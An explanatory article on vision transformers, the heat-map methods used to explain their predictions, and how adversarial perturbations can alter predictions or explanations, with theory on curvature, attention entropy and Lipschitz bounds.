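# How vision transformers and their explanations hold up under adversarial attack

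## Vision transformers, explanations and adversarial attacks

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It then applies attention, an operation that replaces each vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors. Google researchers introduced the design in 2020, when most image recognition used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older type of model that builds up features from small neighbouring regions of the image. Vision transformers are now used in medical image analysis and as the image encoder in many robot control systems.

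Neither type of network gives reasons for its output, so people usually explain a decision afterwards by computing a heat map of the image regions that most influenced it. The prediction and the heat map both depend on the pixel values, so an attacker who controls the pixels can try to alter either one, and changes too small to see can be enough.

### From an image to a prediction

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network first built for machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. Most later experiments use their ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches, usually written ViT-B/16.

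Suppose its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With height H, width W and patch side P, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16 \times 16} = 196,$$

which form a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. A learned matrix maps them to a vector of 768 entries, the token (the two sizes happen to agree in this model). The network then adds a learned position vector to every token. At the start of training these position vectors hold no information about where a patch lies, and the network has to learn the layout of the grid from data.

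The network adds a class token to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. This token represents no part of the image and starts with the same learned value for every image. All the tokens pass through twelve layers, and the network then makes its prediction from the class token.

Attention comes first in each layer. Multiplying a token by three learned matrices gives three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much token i should draw on token j. The softmax function turns the 197 scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one, and the new content for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

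$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-Base, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and raising the top score from 2 to 3 increases its weight to 0.84.

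The 197 by 197 table of weights A is the attention map. Each layer runs twelve attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, so one image produces 144 attention maps across the twelve layers. The layer joins the heads' outputs, projects them back to 768 entries per token and adds the result to its input tokens through a residual connection. Each token then passes separately through a small two-layer network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which has its own residual connection. A normalization step precedes both the attention operation and the MLP. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into one score per category. These scores are the logits, written F_c(x) for category c and image x, and the model predicts the category with the highest logit.

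Information from one corner of an image needs many layers to reach the opposite corner in a convolutional network (CNN), but it can get there in the first layer of a ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in that layer already attend to most of the image. This flexibility means that ViTs need more training data. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the ViTs in their study scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size, but they matched or beat the CNNs after pre-training on far larger collections. Anyone comparing the robustness of the two types therefore has to consider each model's training as well as its architecture.

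The cost of attention between all pairs of patches grows with the square of their number, which has pushed designers towards variants:

- Windowed attention: the model that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, proposed computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches, shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information crosses their borders, and merges neighbouring patches as depth grows.
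- Hybrids: the network of Mehta and Rastegari (2021), in *MobileViT*, encodes local detail with convolutions and then relates patches across the whole picture with a transformer.
- Linear attention: Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, replace the exponential with a simpler product of queries and keys, so that cost grows only in proportion to the number of patches, but the resulting weights cannot concentrate sharply on a few of them.

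### Four families of explainer

An attribution method, or explainer, takes a model and one input and scores each feature of that input by its share of the credit or blame for the prediction. For the photograph above, the features may be the 150,528 pixel values or the 196 patches. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions, often unstated, about what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction should be compared with. Two explainers can therefore give different scores for the same prediction even when neither has a bug.

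**Gradients.** The simplest map asks how fast the class score would change if one pixel changed a little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this as the saliency map:

$$M_{\text{sal}}(x) = \left| \frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x} \right| .$$

A single backward pass through the network yields it. In deep networks the result tends to look speckled, because the gradient can differ a good deal between almost identical images. The remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017) is to make n copies of the image, add fresh random noise to each, and average the maps:

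$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A gradient also describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, and that can mislead. Take a model with one input whose output is x up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives the input no credit, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, for instance a black image, to the actual input:

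$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha .$$

In the toy model the integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a credit of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction for the input and the prediction for the baseline. The map therefore depends on which baseline is chosen.

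**Class activation maps.** *Grad-CAM* (2016) works on a late layer of a CNN, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps A^k. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$M_{\text{GC}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

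where Z is the number of positions in a feature map and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A ViT has no such stack, so users build one by arranging the patch tokens back into their 14 by 14 grid. Even then the last layer is no use, since the prediction depends on the class token alone and the patch tokens that leave that layer receive no gradient. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of thirteen explainers on eight networks, take the tokens as they enter the last layer. Another adaptation weights the last attention map with its gradient. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM on a ViT" may have tested different methods.

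**Attention-based methods.** Since a ViT computes attention weights anyway, it is tempting to display them as the explanation. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, working with language models, warned against this: after a few layers every token is already a mixture of many others, so a high weight on token j no longer points to the original input at position j. Their Attention Rollout follows the mixing back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

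$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\, R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I .$$

The heat map is the class token's row of the final matrix, laid out on the patch grid. Rollout leaves out a large part of the network. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the value and output projections, normalization and the MLPs as omissions, and conclude that Rollout's scores are not a faithful attribution of the whole model. Rollout also does not depend on the class being explained, so an image with a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) made such maps class-specific by combining attention with gradients and relevance scores.

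Relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit as a fixed total and hands it back through the network, operation by operation, down to the pixels. The aim is conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer sums to the same amount:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} .$$

The difficulty in a transformer is to decide who gets what when the operation is not a plain sum. AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplies rules for those cases. Where attention weights multiply values, each side receives half of the relevance. At the softmax, an input x_i with output s_i receives

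$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big),$$

and a bias term absorbs whatever this linear approximation misses.

These methods apply to the original ViT but to few other designs. Rollout needs a class token and softmax attention over the whole image, so it was undefined on six of the seven transformer variants in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. AttnLRP's published rules don't cover windows or patch merging. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends the rules to such designs. Without the extended rules, relevance on five models either shrank to zero or grew several times over as it passed down through the layers, but the maps still looked right on a test of whether they pointed to the object.

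**Occlusion-type methods.** The oldest idea needs no access to the inside of the model. Cover part of the picture with a grey square, run the model again, and see how far the class score falls; *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested a classifier like this. RISE replaces the sliding square with thousands of random masks m_i, which hide some regions and leave others visible, and averages the masks with the class score as the weight:

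$$M_{\text{RISE}}(p) = \frac{\sum_{i} m_i(p)\, F_c(m_i \odot x)}{n\,\pi} ,$$

where p is a pixel, m_i(p) is 1 if mask i leaves it visible and 0 if not, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, n is the number of masks and π is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible. LIME also hides regions at random, but then fits a simple linear model to the outcomes and reports its coefficients. All of these run on any architecture. They are slow, and they depend on the model's behaviour on partly blanked images, which it may never have met in training.

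### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation map is stable if small changes to the input barely change it, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, an explainer that paints the same grey square over every image is perfectly stable, but the square contains no information about the model.

A faithful heat map can also change when the prediction does not. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs. At (1.01, 1.00) it relies entirely on the first input, and at (1.00, 1.01) entirely on the second, but it outputs 1.01 both times. A faithful map must flip between these two points, although the inputs barely differ. Some instability in a heat map therefore accurately reflects instability in which inputs the model relies on.

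Faithfulness is the harder of the two to measure, because there is no independent record of what a network relied on. Researchers usually use a perturbation test instead. They replace patches one after another with a neutral value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. They then repeat the test starting with the lowest-ranked patches, where confidence should stay high. A large area between the two curves counts as evidence of faithfulness. On ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues obtained 6.19 for AttnLRP, 1.31 for Rollout, 0.01 for a random ranking and −0.04 for SmoothGrad, which uses averaging to try to clean up the map. The test has the same weakness as occlusion, since its partly blanked images are unlike anything in the training data, and the result depends on the choice of neutral value.

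In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Rollout was by a wide margin one of the steadiest explainers on ViT-B/16, yet its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, against 61% for a random pixel. A model may rely on the background, however, in which case an accurate map would point away from the object. Rollout's perturbation score of 1.31 also suggests that it does capture something. Still, its steadiness is no reason to trust it over a method whose maps change more.

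### What an attacker can do

Camera noise and an adversarial perturbation may be equally large. The difference is that someone has chosen the perturbation. Its size has a limit, the perturbation budget ε, and the usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A budget of 8/255 allows each colour channel of each pixel to move by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which most viewers would not notice. Within that limit the attacker looks for the worst case:

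$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where δ is the change to the image, y the correct answer and L a loss that rises as the model's output moves away from y.

To compare random noise with a deliberate attack, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with weights of equal size. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score grows only with the square root of the number of values, about 388. An attacker who chooses each direction to push the score the same way makes all 150,528 effects add up, so a perturbation of the same size changes the score 388 times as much. Real networks are not linear, but for small perturbations they can be close enough for the comparison to be useful. A model or an explainer can therefore pass every test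 with random noise and still fail badly against a deliberate attack.

An adversarial patch covers only a small area of the image, but the attacker can change the pixels in that area by any amount. The patch can therefore be printed and placed in front of a camera, which makes it the more natural threat to a robot.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, much as saliency maps are computed from the gradient of the class score. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing each pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and projects the perturbation back into the budget after each one. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation, so a model that withstands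 PGD may still fail against a stronger attack.

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's parameters. They can either query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Even an attacker who knows the model may not know which explainer the user runs, and a perturbation aimed at Grad-CAM may not affect Rollout.

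Attackers can pursue three goals, and a chest X-ray that a model correctly labels as pneumonia can illustrate them.

A **prediction attack** makes the model misclassify the X-ray, for example as normal. The attacker can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The heat map may also change, but the attacker does not control how.

An **explanation-only attack** changes the heat map but keeps the predicted label. For example, it might move the heat map from the diseased lung to the shoulder while the label remains "pneumonia". The attacker either maximizes the distance between the old map and the new one or minimizes the distance to a map of their choosing, while keeping the prediction the same. Attacking a gradient-based explainer this way requires second derivatives of the model, because the attacker has to differentiate the explainer itself.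 Sarpong and Commey describe it as well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible change in the prediction. The likely harm is to trust. A radiologist might discard a correct finding because its explanation looks absurd, or an auditor might pass a biased model because its maps look sensible.

A **joint attack** changes the label to "normal" and also controls the heat map, perhaps keeping it unchanged. It threatens any safeguard that treats an odd heat map as a warning sign. Most software explains whatever class the model now predicts, so to keep the map unchanged, the attacker has to make the map for "normal" resemble the earlier map for "pneumonia". The choice of class doesn't matter with Rollout, which produces the same map for every class.

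### Measures

Four measures recur in the experiments on these attacks.

| Measure | Definition | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the stated goal | Higher is better for the attacker |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | Likeness of two images in local brightness, contrast and pattern | 1 means identical; values near 0 mean little in common |
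| Intersection over union | Area that two marked regions share, divided by the area that they cover together | 1 is a perfect match, 0 no overlap |
| Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the attribution map over a set of small changes to the input | Lower means more stable |

Each of these measures requires researchers to make a choice. The success rate of a prediction attack is easy to define, and researchers often count only images that the model originally classified correctly. For explanation attacks, they must decide how much a heat map has to change for the attack to count as a success. SSIM can compare the attacked image with the original, in which case a high value means the tampering is hard to see. It can also compare the two heat maps. An explanation-only attacker wants a low value there, while a joint attacker who keeps the old map to hide the attack wants a high one. Intersection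 over union compares regions with definite edges, so researchers must first apply a threshold to the heat map, such as keeping its top tenth of pixels, before comparing it with a second map or an expert's outline.

Max-Sensitivity needs the most careful interpretation, because its name suggests a worst case. In practice, the tester draws a few random perturbations and reports the largest resulting change in the explanation. Nishankar and colleagues drew three per image. A low value is evidence of stability under noise, but an attacker who deliberately searches the same neighbourhood may find a far larger change.

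## Theory: why small changes can move an explanation

Gradient maps and attention maps can both change sharply when an image barely changes, but for different reasons. A gradient map shows the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel, so it shifts wherever those slopes vary quickly as the image changes. An attention map consists of weights that add up to a fixed total, and how far it can shift depends on how unevenly the model can divide that total. A training choice that makes gradient maps more stable can therefore make attention maps less stable.

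### Curvature and gradient maps

Add a small change δ to an image x. The class score and its gradient become approximately

$$F_c(x+\delta) \approx F_c(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \nabla F_c(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta ,$$

where g is the gradient at x and H is the input Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. H measures curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. The change in the score depends on both g and H, while the change in the gradient depends on H alone. An attacker who wants to move the map and spare the prediction therefore looks for a direction in which the slope is close to zero and the curvature is high.

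A model with two input pixels, F(x) = 3x₁ + 50x₂², has gradient (3, 0) at the point (0, 0), so a saliency map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. The curvature along the second axis is 100. A step of 0.03 along that axis raises the output by 50 × 0.03² = 0.045 and adds 100 × 0.03 = 3 to the second component of the gradient. The gradient turns by 45 degrees to (3, 3), and the map now assigns equal importance to both pixels. The same step along the first axis would raise the output by 0.09, twice as much, without changing the map.

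With a curvature of 10 instead of 100, the gradient would have turned by only 6 degrees. The length of the original gradient matters too. If the original gradient had been (0.3, 0), the step would have turned it by 84 degrees. Most software rescales a heat map before displaying it, so the viewer sees the gradient's direction but not its length. The heat map is therefore easiest to change for images on which the model is nearly flat.

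For a real image, which has 150,528 pixel values instead of two, the relevant quantity is the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value, which is the curvature along the most sharply bending direction. If it stays below λ throughout the neighbourhood, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ cannot change the gradient by more than λ‖δ‖. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses this eigenvalue to measure how fragile a gradient map is. The researchers who first attacked saliency maps had already identified curvature as the cause, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved a related bound in 2019 using the geometry of surfaces. The 2026 paper shows that the geometric and Hessian versions agree up to a scaling factor.

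A one-layer model shows where curvature comes from. Let F(x) = h(w·x), where w holds the weights and h is the activation function. The gradient is h′(w·x)w, and a change δ to the input alters it by at most

$$\sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\| .$$

Sharply bending activation functions and large weights both make the map less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses such a model to compare explainers, and gives this bound for Integrated Gradients with baseline x′:

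$$\Big(\sup|h'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup|h''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-x'\|\Big)\,\|\delta\| .$$

The factor of one half arises because points on the path near the baseline hardly move when the image changes. The bound still depends on curvature, so averaging along the path reduces the problem but does not remove it. SmoothGrad's averaging helps in a similar way, because the mean of the signed gradients over noisy copies of the image equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model, which has less curvature than the original. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this kind of random noise to build a formal guarantee.

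In networks with ReLU activations, the logits are piecewise linear in the pixels, so the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere, even though the gradient jumps at the borders between the linear pieces. Judging stability by the Hessian would therefore make the map look perfectly stable when it is not. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this by explaining the log-probability of the class instead of its logit. The log-probability is a smooth nonlinear function of all the logits, so it has curvature even where they are linear. Their results therefore apply to a slightly different map from the logit gradient that most explanation studies use.

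### Learning rate and curvature

Developers can lower the input curvature directly by penalizing it during training, but this requires second derivatives and made training about four times slower in experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues. They argue that a larger learning rate has much the same effect without the extra computation.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates each weight by subtracting the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate η. For a single weight θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. This brings θ closer to the minimum only if h is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 200. At 0.1, it leaves any minimum with a curvature above 20. Large learning rates therefore steer training toward flat minima, and the effect is strongest just below the rate at which training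 breaks down, a region known as the edge of stability.

A heat map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels, however, and not the weights. The connection is that the first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so any small change to the pixels has the same effect on that layer's output as some small change to its weights. A model that is insensitive to changes in its weights must then be fairly insensitive to changes in its input. In simplified form, the chain of inequalities is

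$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}(H_\theta)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c\,\eta}, \qquad c(x) = \sum_{l} \frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}(x)\|^2} .$$

Here H_x and H_θ are the Hessians with respect to pixels and weights, tr sums the curvatures over all the weights, θ_l holds the weights of layer l, and h_{l−1} is the signal entering that layer. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the larger of two learning rates gives the lower expected input curvature. The assumptions are that SGD runs at a constant learning rate and has nearly converged in a stable region, that the loss is twice differentiable in both weights and pixels, and that c does not fall as the learning rate rises.

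The derivation is weaker than the word "proposition" suggests. It lowers an upper bound on the curvature, but the curvature itself need not fall unless it was already close to that bound. The proof also splits the Hessian into two parts and discards one because it vanishes as the model's confidence approaches 100%. But for a classifier trained on log-probabilities, the retained part shrinks at the same rate, so discarding the other relies on earlier measurements in which the retained part accounted for the largest curvatures. The paper describes the result as a trend in expectation, which does not rank any two individual models. It tests the assumption about c on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where c did rise with the learning rate.

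Proposition 1 also does not cover adaptive optimizers, which set a separate step size for each weight. Developers normally train vision transformers (ViTs) with these optimizers. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) had to rescale a ViT's weight matrices before they could train it with a form of SGD, training they describe as impossible under the traditional recipes.

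### Entropy and attention maps

The entropy of a token's attention weights measures how evenly the token spreads them:

$$\text{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij} .$$

With 197 tokens, the entropy ranges from 0, when one token receives all the weight, to log 197 ≈ 5.28, when all tokens receive equal weight. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens that share the attention.

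Proposition 2 of Mehrpanah and colleagues concerns the lowest entropy that a layer can reach, Ent_min. It defines the sensitivity of an attention map A as the largest distance an attack can move it:

$$R(A) = \max_{A'}\,\|A' - A\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Ent}(A') \ge \text{Ent}_{\min},$$

and states that R falls as Ent_min rises. In other words, the lower the entropy that attention can reach, the further an attack can move it. The proof is short. Raising the minimum entropy removes some attention maps from the set of permitted ones and adds none, so the largest distance within the set cannot grow. With two tokens and no minimum, attention can swing from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. A minimum of 0.33 restricts it to the range between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 1.13. A minimum of 0.67 leaves only the range between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), a distance of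 0.28.

Large attention scores make low entropy possible. A token with scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens gives them attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If an attack changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, a Euclidean distance of about 0.48 from the original weights. Doubling the matrix that turns tokens into scores makes the original scores 4, 0 and 0, and the same change to the tokens now gives 2, 2 and 0. The weights go from 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, a distance of about 0.67. The doubling also lowers the entropy of the original weights from 0.67 to 0.18.

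Zhai and colleagues proved how fast the minimum falls. Let σ be the norm of the combined query and key matrix times the norm of the matrix of dot products between tokens, which together limit the size of the scores. For T tokens,

$$\text{Ent}(A_i) \ge \log\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}},$$

and some inputs and weights attain the bound exactly. For 197 tokens it gives 5.28 at σ = 0, 3.67 at σ = 5 and only 0.09 at σ = 10. Training with a larger learning rate tends to increase σ. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the default rate for a well-tuned ViT, the attention entropy fell almost to zero and training diverged. In the ViTs of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the average entropy was 5.3 in every layer at a learning rate of 0.001 and between 4.0 and 4.9 at a rate of 0.45. The large learning rate that should flatten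 the model for gradient maps thus gives attention maps more room to move.

Proposition 2 has an important gap, though. The maximum in its definition runs over every attention map with enough entropy, whether or not an attacker with a limited budget could produce it. It measures the size of the room and not how far someone can walk in it with a few small steps. For small steps the relevant quantity is the slope of the softmax function, which Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, analyse in detail. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights, the slope is at most

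$$p_1\,(1 - p_1 + p_2),$$

which never exceeds one half. With two tokens, the exact slope is 0.5 when they share the attention equally and 0.02 when one of them holds 99% of it. Attention spread evenly over 197 tokens is insensitive as well, with a slope of 0.005. A head that concentrates on one token has a long way to fall, but a small push in its scores hardly moves it. The worked example contains the same effect. Per unit of change in the scores, the weights moved by 0.34 before the doubling and by 0.24 after it. They moved further in total only because the score change had doubled too. Whether low entropy makes an attention map fragile under a given budget therefore depends on which of these effects is larger, and Proposition 2 does not settle that.

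The minimum entropy may also be of little use in large trained models. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) estimated a quantity closely related to σ in two pretrained language models, BERT and GPT-2, and found values on the order of 100 to 1,000. At such values the minimum entropy is practically zero, and the proposition allows any attention map to turn into any other. If pretrained ViTs have scores of similar size, the proposition cannot separate robust ViTs from fragile ones.

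### Tests on small models

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested both propositions mainly on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 (a common CNN) and a ViT-B/16. For each of 500 images, they searched for the perturbation that rotated the attribution map the most, with a slight penalty for changing the output. The sensitivity is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the original map and the new one. It is 0 for an unchanged map and 1.41 for a map at right angles to the original. The two-pixel example above would score 0.77.

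| Model | Map | Ordinary learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16, softmax attention | Gradient | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ViT-B/16, softmax attention | Last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16, softmax attention | Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16, kernelized attention | Last-layer attention | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16, kernelized attention | Rollout | 0.29 | 0.17 |
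| ViT-B/16, kernelized attention | Attention combined with gradients | 0.73 | 1.01 |

On the ResNet-50, the high learning rate cut the typical rotation of the gradient map from about 36 degrees to 6, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty on the input gradient did about as well, with a sensitivity of 0.11 and 84% accuracy, but took four times as much computation. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function after training reduced the sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

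The improvement is smaller on the ViT. A single large learning rate made the training diverge, so the experiment used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier, against 0.001 for both in the baseline. It also replaced the ViT's usual activation function, the smooth GELU, with ReLU. An ordinary learning rate with GELU also gave a sensitivity of 0.07, although accuracy was 63% against 73%. So for gradient maps on a standard ViT, GELU may already provide much of the stability that the higher learning rate would bring.

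The gain did not extend to softmax attention maps. Rollout became almost three times as sensitive, while the last layer's raw attention did not change. Penalizing the input gradient also raised Rollout's sensitivity, to 0.30, so the problem is not specific to the learning rate. Average entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03 with the higher learning rate, in the direction expected from Proposition 2. But 5.26 is almost the maximum, equivalent to spreading attention over 192 tokens, so the baseline model's Rollout maps were stable partly because they were nearly uniform.

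Results on two smaller datasets suggest that entropy may not be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, all the softmax models had an average entropy within a fraction of a percent of the maximum, yet the sensitivity of their last-layer attention ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the training method. These entropies were measured on unattacked images, whereas the proposition concerns the lowest entropy that an attack can reach, so the two can differ widely.

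A further experiment tested whether normalization was responsible by replacing softmax with kernelized attention, a relative of the linear attention in EfficientViT. Kernelized attention passes queries and keys through a simple function and multiplies them without dividing by a total, so raising one weight no longer lowers the others. With this change, the higher learning rate did reduce the sensitivity of last-layer attention and Rollout, although Rollout's 0.17 was still above the softmax baseline's 0.12. Maps that combine attention with gradients became more sensitive. The benefit appeared only when the simple function was GELU, and four alternatives without normalization behaved much like softmax. Removing normalization is therefore not sufficient, and why GELU works remains unexplained.

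All these models were small and trained from scratch, mostly on a few thousand images, whereas ViTs used in practice are normally pretrained at large scale. Developers who switch to kernelized attention cannot reuse those pretrained weights. The two architectures also do not always rank in the same order. On STL-10, another small dataset, the ViT's gradient maps had a sensitivity of 0.69, compared with 0.27 for a ResNet.

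The attack may have been weak. It limited the perturbation's total length to 1, in units of the standard deviation of the pixel values. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 is more than twenty times as long. For Integrated Gradients on the baseline ResNet-50, random perturbations gave a sensitivity of 0.20, while the search for the worst case gave only 0.10. Either the random perturbations were larger or the search missed much worse cases nearby, so the low values in the table are not proof of robustness.

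### How smooth is self-attention?

Other theoretical work asks how much the output of an attention layer can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\| .$$

A small K for a whole classifier would guarantee its predictions against every attack within some budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

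Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a simple example, each token is a single number, all the learned weights are one, and three tokens have the values 0, s and −s. The token at 0 has a score of zero with every token, so its output is the plain average of all three. If it moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards s, and the shift is faster when the other two tokens are further apart. The slope of its output is the variance of the three values plus one third, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10, and grows without limit as s increases. Kim and colleagues also designed a variant that scores tokens by their distance instead of their dot product, and it does have a Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share the same weights.

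In an actual transformer, normalization keeps the tokens within a fixed radius, and there standard attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues showed that, for n tokens within a radius R,

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n\big)^{1/2},$$

where V is the value matrix and A now stands for the combined query and key matrix. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and they proved that the worst case really does grow that fast over the range of lengths that matters in practice. In a simplified layer with V equal to the identity, the worst case for the 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16 is at least about 14. Doubling the width and height of the image raises the number of tokens to 785 and this figure to about 28.

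The local constant grows more slowly on typical inputs than in the worst case. With passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length in BERT. It grew with the square root on inputs that Castin and colleagues constructed to produce that growth, and in pretrained GPT-2 it could grow even faster because longer passages had larger token vectors. A sequence of identical tokens has a local constant of only 1 under the same simplification. The constant therefore depends heavily on the input, and Yudin and colleagues obtained a tighter bound by taking the actual attention weights into account. On a pretrained ViT-L, a larger ViT, their bound was closer to the true value than earlier bounds in their comparison over 5,000 images.

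Yudin and colleagues also used their analysis to train smoother models. They added a penalty that pushes each head towards either very even or very concentrated attention, where the softmax slope is low. For a ViT-B on CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably reduced the local Lipschitz constant. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255 rose from 27% to 33%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to 89%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, so the model still misclassified almost every image.

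None of these bounds applies directly to explanations. Limiting how fast an output changes limits the size of the gradient, but a small gradient can still change direction abruptly. The slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1, yet it reverses from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03. For attention maps, the problem is that the bounds cover the layer's output and not its attention weights. If two tokens have the same value vector, attention can shift entirely from one to the other, so that the heat map highlights a different part of the image, without changing the layer's output.

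### From bounds to a particular model

Suppose a developer wants to know how far an attack with a budget of 8/255 could move a trained ViT's heat maps. The learning rate used in training helps little, because Proposition 1 compares averages over training runs. The developer could estimate the largest curvature at a given image, but that estimate applies only very close to that image, and the curvature may be quite different at the edge of the budget.

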